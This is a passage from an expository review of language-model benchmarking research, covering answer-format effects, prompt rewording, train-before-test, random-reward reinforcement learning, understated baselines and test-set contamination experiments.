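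| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Fan concludes that structured output harms models that have little capacity to spare on the task. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, no format made a significant difference. Haiku's main problem, however, was the limit of 2,048 tokens. Almost half of its JSON replies reached that limit, and when Fan raised it to 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. The study reports no parse failures, but its extractor took the last number in a reply if it found no final answer, so a truncated reply could still count as parsed. GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy is better evidence for Fan's explanation, because none of its replies reached the limit and raising it barely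 helped.

The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected by format is weaker than the table suggests. It scored 93% in one JSON condition, but 60% and 63% in two later repeats. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service, since scores in the other conditions stayed stable. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

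With a simpler JSON form that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as they did without a form. This helps reconcile Fan's results with those of *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which used simple forms in four formats and found no loss for Haiku 4.5 or two other recent closed models. An older closed model, GPT-5-nano, lost 5.2 points on average, and six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points.

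Lee and colleagues traced most of the loss in accuracy to the request for a format. Software that forced the models to write valid structures raised compliance from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy stayed roughly the same, below that of free replies. The models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second step. An evaluator who needs structured replies can therefore let the model finish its reasoning first.

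### When the question is reworded

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording of the problems themselves. It tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of difficult mathematics problems). One language model reworded the problems, for example by turning a problem into a story or setting it in a chef's kitchen. A second discarded rewordings that had changed the correct answer, which left about 20 per problem. A third graded the replies.

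For each model and benchmark, the team calculated the share of problems the model answered correctly under at least one wording and the share it answered correctly under every wording. The difference between these two shares averaged 74.7 points over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. It consists of two groups of problems:

- 45.9% that the model got right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewording
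- 28.8% that it got wrong in the original wording and right in at least one rewording

The span of 74.7 points cannot be compared with a gap between two templates, because a template applies to the whole test, whereas the lower end of this span uses the worst wording for each problem separately. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of failing each problem under each wording. Its expected score is 95% under every wording, so the expected gap between any two wordings is zero. But its chance of solving a given problem under all of 21 wordings is only 0.95²¹, or 34%, and its chance of solving it under at least one is almost 100%, so the span would be 66 points.

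Phi-4's results on GSM8K were similar. It scored 93.4% on the original wording, solved 38.2% of the problems under every wording, and solved 99.2% under at least one. The gap between these last two figures grows with the number of rewordings. Testing a single random rewording found 30% of the problems on which correctness changed, and testing five found 74%.

Rewording changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct, but a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 percentage points. Losses exceeded gains in all 12 combinations where the original score was above 60%, and in only half of the others. Given the average original score of 59.4%, the models lost about 77% of their correct answers under at least one rewording and corrected about 71% of their wrong ones. Because these proportions are close, the overall imbalance is weak evidence that the original wording favoured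 the models.

Some kinds of rewording clearly lowered accuracy. Recasting a problem as a programming task turned 41.2% of correct answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. For a model with the average original score, accuracy would fall by about 16 percentage points. Breaking a problem into smaller questions was the most damaging change and turned 48.9% of correct answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for adding extra spaces.

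No human checked the rewordings, so it is unclear whether they all kept the original meaning. The paper's example of the most damaging kind of rewording is a problem about the thickness of four books. The original states how much thinner the third book is than the second, while the new version, which the paper prints in shortened form, makes that difference the question. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The shortened form leaves out the measurements, and if the full version did too, Phi-4 was right and the checking model was wrong. Some rewordings were also deliberately ambiguous. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write and check the rewordings and grade the answers, the average loss fell from 45.9% of problems to between 34.0% and 36.2%.

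### Telling overfitting from sensitivity

A model that has overfit to a benchmark's published format should score higher in that format than in equivalent ones, not just vary from prompt to prompt. If a model scores 80% in the published template and 78%, 79%, 81% and 82% in four others, the published one has no advantage. If the other four scores are 73%, 74%, 74% and 75%, the model does six points worse on average outside the published template, but the new templates might be harder. A model that had no chance to train on the published format would be a useful comparison, because its score should drop less if overfitting is the cause. Mehta's study cannot show whether a model has overfit to the format, because it measures only the gap between the best and worst of five templates.

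Rewording questions can lower scores more often than it raises them. In Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues' *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 34 models answered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in the original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On MMLU, 28 models did better with the original questions than with random mixtures of wordings, five did about the same and one did worse, a split that symmetric noise would not produce.

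The template stayed the same, so tuning to the template is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or the paraphrases may have been harder to understand. Lunardi and colleagues suspect leakage because more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was not significant. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also reports a drop on reworded ARC questions, for two models of about 7 billion parameters. It does not separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording either.

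A later study, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller losses from paraphrasing. It applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and reported the largest average drop for each kind. Paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and the scores of six open models by at most 1.2, though GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Typing errors and altered spacing lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Such errors make a question harder to read, so these losses are weak evidence of overfitting. The small losses from paraphrasing do not rule out leakage. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may make questions easier by standardising their language, which could hide a loss.

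Questions that no model has seen would help to separate the explanations. If a kind of rewording simply makes questions harder, it should lower scores on unseen questions too. Leakage should cause a loss only on leaked questions. Format overfitting should cause a loss whenever the template changes, even on new questions. Thakur, Lunardi, Romanou and their colleagues all reworded public benchmarks, so their studies don't allow this comparison.

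### Reporting a range over several templates

Sclar and colleagues proposed that evaluators report the range of scores over several plausible formats, and Mehta added that they should also publish the parse rate. Running the full test under ten templates costs about ten times as much as running it once. Evaluators can reduce this cost by using a search that runs most of its questions in the formats that look best or worst. One such search, FormatSpread, explored 320 formats for GPT-3.5 at an average cost of less than $10 per task.

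The result depends on which templates the evaluator includes. A single template that a model cannot follow can determine the whole range of its scores, and adding templates can widen that range but cannot narrow it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts per task. Choosing prompts that suited a particular model could put any of the six in first place, even those that came last with the default prompts. Evaluators therefore need to fix the templates before they see any scores, and an average over all of them is harder to manipulate than the best result.

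How much a change of prompt affects rankings depends largely on how far apart the models' scores are. The models that Lunardi and colleagues tested ranged in average accuracy from chance level to 87%, and paraphrasing left their order almost unchanged. On each benchmark, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single change to the prompts altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows how both results can be true. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst of 15 models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle often swapped places, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

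When two models have similar scores, the range of the difference between them on each template is more useful than a separate range for each model. Model A might score 60%, 70% and 80% under three templates, and model B 57%, 66% and 76%. Their ranges largely overlap, but A leads by three or four points on every template.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this measure to study models with tools. They asked questions about molecules in five wordings. One model's lead over another typically varied by 17 points across the wordings when the models had to decide whether to call a program that computed the answer, but by only two points when the prompt already contained the program's output. Some models called the program with certain wordings but not others, so the authors recommend reporting how often each model calls its tools.

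Using a language model as judge removes many extraction errors, but the judge's own prompt is another source of variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to a judge that graded four models on factual questions. The models' rankings changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, although the judge's agreement with humans seemed largely unaffected.

Reporting results for several templates reduces the benefit of tuning a model to one of them. Developers could respond by training on many templates, which may help users as well as raise scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that training on more templates raised both average performance and performance under the worst template, though each added template helped less than the one before. Choosing a single template for training was unreliable because the best one varied from model to model.

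## Training models on a benchmark's task and answer format

Changing a prompt shows how much a trained model depends on a format, but not how training produced that dependence. To study this, researchers train models on a benchmark's task or reward them for using its answer format, then measure how much scores rise or how much the gaps between models shrink.

### Giving every model the same practice

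In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training. A developer might add question-and-answer data to pre-training, or choose pre-training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not consider this cheating, because the test items stay out of the training data. But some developers do much more of it than others, so a gap between two models' scores may partly reflect how much each was trained on the test task.

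They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so they divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Models that use more computation in pre-training generally score higher, and the comparison had to allow for this. They estimated each model's computation, C, as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted this equation:

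accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the amount of computation at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is the rate at which accuracy then rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones with the same computation. The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

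Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which is not significantly different from zero. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and many of them had previously done no better than guessing.

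To check the method, the team deliberately gave copies of the older models an unfair advantage by training them for one pass through the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After the team trained both groups further, the gap was 0.6 points on each test.

Training on 600,000 mathematics examples can teach a model mathematics as well as the answer format, so the GSM8K result does not isolate the effect of format. Another of the team's experiments comes closer to isolating it. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, evaluators usually score each option by the probability the model assigns to its text, without showing the model a list of options. On MMLU, they show the model the options and have it choose one. The team tried both styles on all three benchmarks. The table shows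 the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models with the same computation.

| Benchmark | Scored by option text | Options listed | Options listed, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The questions were the same in both styles, so the newer models' lead came mainly from being better at picking from a list, not from knowing more answers. Leakage is a less likely cause, since a model that had memorised the answers should usually have led in both styles. This skill at picking from a list carried over to three different benchmarks and would be useful to someone who needs a model to do that, so the result is not format overfitting in the narrow sense.

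The adjustment also changes comparisons between model families. Before practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. After practice, all three families improved with computation at about the same rate, and none stood out. The adjustment also affects claims that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above guessing only at around 10²² operations of pre-training, about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After practice on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

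Giving older and newer models the same practice data before testing them shows that the newer models behave as if they had already trained on such tasks. It cannot prove that they had, because most developers keep their pre-training data secret. It could also hide a real improvement if the newer models had learned something useful that the older ones then picked up from the practice data.

### Rankings after equal practice

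If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make model rankings differ between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's own training set. In both conditions, they used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings from each pair of benchmarks agreed.

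The average agreement between benchmarks, measured by tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, so two typical benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after it. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) describes the practical problem that a company choosing a model by its MMLU score might choose a different one by ARC Challenge.

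Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning did not create the agreement by making the models more alike. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the base models by how well they predicted recent text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and a research archive. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The agreement was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, whose post-training makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

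The choice of benchmarks probably favored the method. The team excluded six because of problems such as fine-tuning failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and only two of the remaining 24 require the model to write an answer. The wide range of model sizes also makes agreement more likely, but it cannot explain the rise in agreement because the range was the same before fine-tuning.

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both papers, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and considers them broken but fixable. The case for fixing them rests on their rankings of models. Zhang and colleagues point to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose rankings largely held on other image tests even though the scores changed. Their results suggest that rankings on language benchmarks can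 also hold on other tests, provided every model has been trained for the benchmark first. A score of 70% would then mean little by itself, but a developer could use one model's lead over another to choose the better starting point for further training.

After models were trained on the benchmarks' tasks and answer formats, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks, up from 70% before. Models with more pre-training computation scored higher on this factor. These results support the view that the benchmarks measure something in common, and suggest that many of them add little information beyond what a few would provide.

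### Random and format-only rewards

In 2025, researchers disputed whether reinforcement learning had made Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics or had only changed how they answered. The dispute began with *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards. *Same Answer, New Box* notes that rewarding any reply that contained a \boxed{} expression, right or wrong, added 13.8 points. Rewarding format alone produced almost half the gain of rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

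The effects of a random reward need not cancel out, even though the reward contains no information about the answer, because of how the training method, GRPO, limits its updates. For each question, GRPO samples a group of replies, then makes the better-rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely. To keep each update small, it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once the probability has moved by a set fraction in that direction.

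Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with limits set 20% either side of a token's starting probability. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 only downward pushes count, and below 0.4 only upward ones, so random rewards tend to keep the token near its starting point. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. The upper limit never applies because no probability can exceed 1, but below 0.68 it is still the case that only upward pushes count. Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write.

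Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler setting, where the model chose between two equally good options. GRPO pushed the model towards the option it had preferred at the start, whereas REINFORCE, an older method, behaved as expected.

This mechanism does not explain which habits the random rewards strengthened in Qwen. Shao and colleagues pointed to its habit of reasoning in the style of program code, but the answer format is another candidate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. In one condition the strings came with an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final number after four hash signs, and in the other they came without it. The results differed greatly, and the paper concludes that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that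 random updates then reinforce. The model could not have learned any mathematics from the training inputs, since they contained no real problems. But the instruction covered both reasoning and format, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

### Understated starting scores

A gain can also look too large because the score before training was measured too low. In the May 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, another that trained on a single example, and three that rewarded a model's own confidence. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those from official or standardised evaluations of the same Qwen models. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested correctly.

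The error adds directly to the reported gain:

reported gain = (score after training − true starting score) + (true starting score − reported starting score)

Suppose a model scores 62% with a suitable prompt but only 48% in a paper's baseline test. If it scores 68% after training, the paper will report a gain of 20 points, of which 14 come from the faulty baseline. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, solved examples, recommended sampling settings and better answer extraction could produce much of the improvement that these papers credited to training.

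Wu and colleagues found one cause when they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The official chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, greatly lowered the base model's accuracy on MATH-500. This makes sense because a base model has not been trained on such dialogues. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy the model could reach without the template. The instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained with the template, gained little from any reward.

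The essay shows that the seven papers often lacked a sound baseline for measuring improvement. It leaves open whether reinforcement learning can improve reasoning. Faulty baselines could explain why random rewards helped Qwen much more than Llama only if the prompts had understated Qwen's ability by more than Llama's.

### Signs that the models knew MATH-500

Wu and colleagues suspected leakage because the gains depended on both the model and the benchmark. To test for it, they gave each model the first part of each problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model did this when given the first 60% of the text. AIME is a US school mathematics competition, and LiveMathBench is a collection of new problems. The table uses the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench.

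| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 problems, and Llama to 2.4%. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. A model is very unlikely to reconstruct half of the missing texts through mathematical skill, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. We cannot tell from these results how many points the leak added to an ordinary MATH-500 score, since a model may be able to solve a problem it remembers even without the memory.

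To test whether leakage explained the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing. Because the answers had many decimal places, an all-or-nothing reward would almost always have been zero, so they used a reward between 0 and 1 that fell as the error grew. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to format learning. These gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

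Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, not mathematical strength, is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Leakage is a plausible main cause, but the experiment changed more than whether the problems were new. Long calculations allow fewer different methods than competition problems do, and they may not benefit from the code-like reasoning that Shao and colleagues had described. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison. The gains from random rewards largely vanished there too, which fits the leakage explanation, though the test has only 30 problems and they are hard.

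*Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that strong models can benefit from random rewards without leakage. Supporters of this explanation report gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculate that the bias from GRPO's limits is too small for a model to learn from. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limits mainly make a model's output less varied. It treats its training data as clean because none of the datasets is among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. But that list cannot rule out copies in a web crawl, and a model could remember the test even if this training data were clean. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

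The proposed causes can also work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, Qwen already gave high probability to the correct answers on MATH-500 but low probability to the required answer format. Learning the format then let it output the answers it had memorized. One study could therefore attribute the same points to format, another to a faulty baseline and a third to leakage, so adding the three effects together would be wrong. A better experiment would remove one possible cause at each step by giving the starting model its best prompt, grading all replies with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer, and testing on new competition problems of similar difficulty.

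### How much of the gain is format

*Same Answer, New Box* carried out the grading step on models that other teams had released. It compared base models with versions that had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC Challenge, which lie outside mathematics. It graded the replies with extractors copied from public code, and then with one that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text. The part of the gain that disappears is the format gain:

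format share = (gain with public extractor − gain with tolerant extractor) ÷ gain with public extractor

Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed a clear gain, averaging 22.5 points under the public extractors but only 4.0 under the tolerant one. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the gain. The base models mostly wrote answers such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained models put the letter in a box, where most of the public extractors searched first. When language models read a sample of the replies without seeing the answer key, the estimated share due to format was 77%.

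The share of the gain that comes from format depends heavily on the extractor and the model. In one comparison, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's ARC Challenge score by 30.6 points under extractors that read only boxes, but by 1.0 point under one that also searched the text for letters. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another method, format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain, with a margin of about 20 points either way. That base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the format gain was also close to zero for extractors that read only the box, because both the base and the trained models nearly always boxed the answers they stated. These results are consistent with the 13.8 points in *Spurious Rewards*, because the possible format gain depends on how the starting prompt makes a base model answer.

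The paper did not repeat the developers' evaluations, so the 82% does not apply to their published scores. Its result is still the most direct measurement of format learning here, because it separates changes in the answers from changes in where the model writes them.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained base models on the benchmark's task and format before testing them. Ordinary train-before-test needs a training set, and the choice of set affects the score. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by over 16%. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which they use to teach the model the format through reinforcement learning. The model then trains on the benchmark's questions without the answer key, and earns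 a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27.1 points on average. After Wang and Heckel trained all of them on the task and answer format, the gap almost disappeared. But versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, kept a clear lead.

Some of the original gap may have arisen because the published figures it relied on understated the starting scores. The training could also have taught the base model to reason better, in which case the fine-tuned versions had gained a real ability, but one that is easy to acquire. And it could have helped the model recall leaked answers. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half. The models therefore probably did not just overfit to the training questions,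 but if MATH-500 had leaked earlier, both halves would have been affected.

### Telling a prompt writer how the grader works

Fitting a model's output to a grader can be open and legitimate. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. The prompt writer sees ten questions, gpt-oss-20b's replies and whether each was correct. Its instructions also include the benchmark's answer-extraction rules. It then writes one prompt for the whole benchmark and is rewarded according to that prompt's accuracy.

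For BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the ordinary prompt already included an instruction for gpt-oss-20b to finish with "The answer is X." A prompt from the trained writer includes the same instruction and adds others to work through every step, check the result and never guess. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both prompts specify the format the extractor needs. Average accuracy on test questions rose from about 15% to 27% on this benchmark, and from 35% to 52% on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles.

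Some of this gain could still come from gpt-oss-20b following the required format more reliably. Grading the replies with a more tolerant extractor would show how much. The prompts were also partly specific to the model. When the prompt writer trained on Enigmata wrote prompts for other models, a larger gpt-oss model gained 12.3 points on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7 and Gemma 4 lost 3.4.

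The training does not change gpt-oss-20b's weights, and anyone can read the prompt and try it on another model. The resulting score is a fair measure of what gpt-oss-20b can do with that prompt.

### Potential or performance as released

Train-before-test removes the effect of unequal preparation, but it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on every benchmark at three learning rates, which took 4,392 training runs, and kept the best run for each model and benchmark. They argue that evaluators could save money by using fewer benchmarks, because rankings on one benchmark carry over to others.

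The method also requires fine-tuning access, which outsiders often lack. Some companies do not let customers readily fine-tune their commercial models, and even when they do, an outsider may be unable to give every model identical training. Many newer benchmarks have no training set. Wang and Heckel's version mostly solves this problem, but it still requires updating the model's weights.

Which score matters more depends on how the model will be used. Suppose model A scores 70% as released and 74% after training on the benchmark's task, while model B scores 55% and 78%. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data should probably start with B. Someone who will use the model as released should choose A, because its better preparation is a real advantage for them. In July 2025, Zhang and colleagues recommended that train-before-test become a default part of benchmarking. In the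 2026 version of their paper, they still recommend making it standard, but alongside direct testing, which they consider the better guide to whether a model is ready to use.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing can cancel the advantage some gain from earlier training on similar tasks. This does not solve leakage, because a model that has memorised the test answers may still retain them after fine-tuning. The other models would receive the same fine-tuning without those answers, so the first model's lead could persist and be mistaken for greater potential.

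## Putting test items into training data on purpose

Anyone who suspects leakage in a released model usually lacks two facts: which items the model saw, and what it would have scored without them. Wu and colleagues' evidence of leakage in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, left open how many points it had added. Researchers who insert the items themselves can supply both facts. They choose what the model sees, and they keep an unexposed comparison. They either train a second model in the same way without the items, or pick some of the benchmark's items at random and leave them out:

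effect of the leak = accuracy on inserted items − accuracy on comparable items left out

Researchers have to choose at random which test items to include in the training data, because items that leak by accident may be easier or better known than the rest. Leaving some items out for comparison takes less compute than training a second model, but it understates the effect if training on some items also helps the model with the others, as it did in Chai and colleagues' experiments.

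The same thing happened in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 7B on copies or rewordings of half the items in three reasoning and coding benchmarks, then tested it on both halves. A later version reports gains of up to 22 percentage points, even on items left out of training, but usually no gain on related benchmarks. Because scores rose on both halves, subtracting one from the other could have hidden most of this effect. Some of the gain may not come from leakage, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the training solutions and Olmo may have learned from its reasoning.

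### Tiny models with record scores

The crudest version of the experiment trains a model on the test until it memorizes the answers. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, did this with six models of 23 to 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained each model on the test items from nine of the ten public tests in HELM-lite, a benchmark with a leaderboard, in some cases for 100 passes.

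The smallest model scored 98.6% on GSM8K and 82.8% on MMLU, above the leaderboard's best scores in May 2025 of 95.6% and 80.9%. It scored 0% on OpenBookQA, the test left out of its training.

Guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%, so the model that scored zero was presumably not naming an option at all, and lacked the answer format as well as the knowledge. When the team left out MMLU instead, T5-base and GPT-2 scored 23.4% and 27.2%, close to the score from guessing.

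One exception was a pair of HELM-lite tests based on the same dataset, Natural Questions. Two of the three BART models that trained on only one of them still scored between 68% and 73% on the other, supposedly unseen test.

The experiment shows how high a score leakage alone can produce. It is a worst case, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of a few accidental copies of test items.

### From one copy of a test to 3,162

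Schaeffer and colleagues pre-trained models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 whole copies of the MATH test set. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each copy replaced web text, so adding copies didn't change the total amount of text a model trained on. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 21% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest one's.

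A model earned a point only if it wrote a solution with the right final answer. With up to 10 copies of the test items in the training data, scores stayed close to those of the clean models, which solved almost no problems. Near 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, although those copies made up a smaller share of their training text.

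The team then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems. One reworded them but kept the numbers, and the other changed only the numbers, and therefore the answers. In the reported results, which go up to 316 copies, no model solved more than two of the 5,000 problems (0.04%) in either version. A model that had not trained on the test problems did equally well. The gains had come from memorised text, not from mathematical skill. However, such small models had almost no mathematical skill, so the experiment cannot show how memory and skill combine in a model that could solve many of the problems without having seen them.

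Further training could weaken a model's memory of the test items. When the team trained some models for up to 16 times as long on fresh web text, those that had never seen the MATH solutions got better at predicting them, while those heavily exposed to the solutions got worse.

Fine-tuning on MATH's official training set had a similar effect. It improved predictions of the test solutions in models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, and worsened them in models trained on more. On problems with changed numbers, it improved predictions in 14 of 17 conditions, so models could learn some mathematics while forgetting the test. A drop in score after such training may therefore reflect earlier leakage rather than lost ability. This partly eases the concern that a leak would survive train-before-test, since the shared fine-tuning may erase part of what a model has memorised.

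### How recitation breaks down

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, and at higher values it chooses less probable ones more often. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, temperatures up to 0.56 made little difference to the scores. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen up to 10 copies of the test items, but cut those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40.

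Raising the temperature hurts recall of long solutions more than short ones because each token is another chance for error. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a 99% probability. At temperature 0 it reproduces the solution perfectly. At temperature 1 it reproduces 100 tokens without error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and 400 tokens with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 2%. Measured accuracy followed a similar pattern. For the largest model with 316 copies in its training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

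In practice, a model's confidence often grows as it gets further into a text it has memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues described this with a formula for the loss at token t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token:

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

The sum of these losses determines the chance of reciting the whole solution:

- If E is above zero, some risk of error remains at every token, and the chance falls exponentially with length.
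- If E is near zero and α is at most 1, the risk shrinks too slowly, and long enough solutions still fail.
- If E is near zero and α is above 1, the risk shrinks so fast that the chance levels off above zero, even for very long solutions.

Schaeffer and colleagues call sampling at high temperature a "truth serum" because it separates recitation from real ability. They tested it only on models that could do little except recite. A capable model also makes more mistakes at high temperatures, though it may correct a mistake or reach the answer another way. The method would probably help less with multiple-choice tests, where the memorised answer can be a single letter.

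### The claim about a single copy

One copy of the test barely changed the scores, but it did lower the loss on the test solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from this that a single copy can be worth more than an infinite amount of computation spent on clean text. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve that relates the average loss L to the amount of computation C used in pre-training:

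L(C) = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however large C became. For clean text, E was 3.594, and almost all the models trained with a single copy had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.035.

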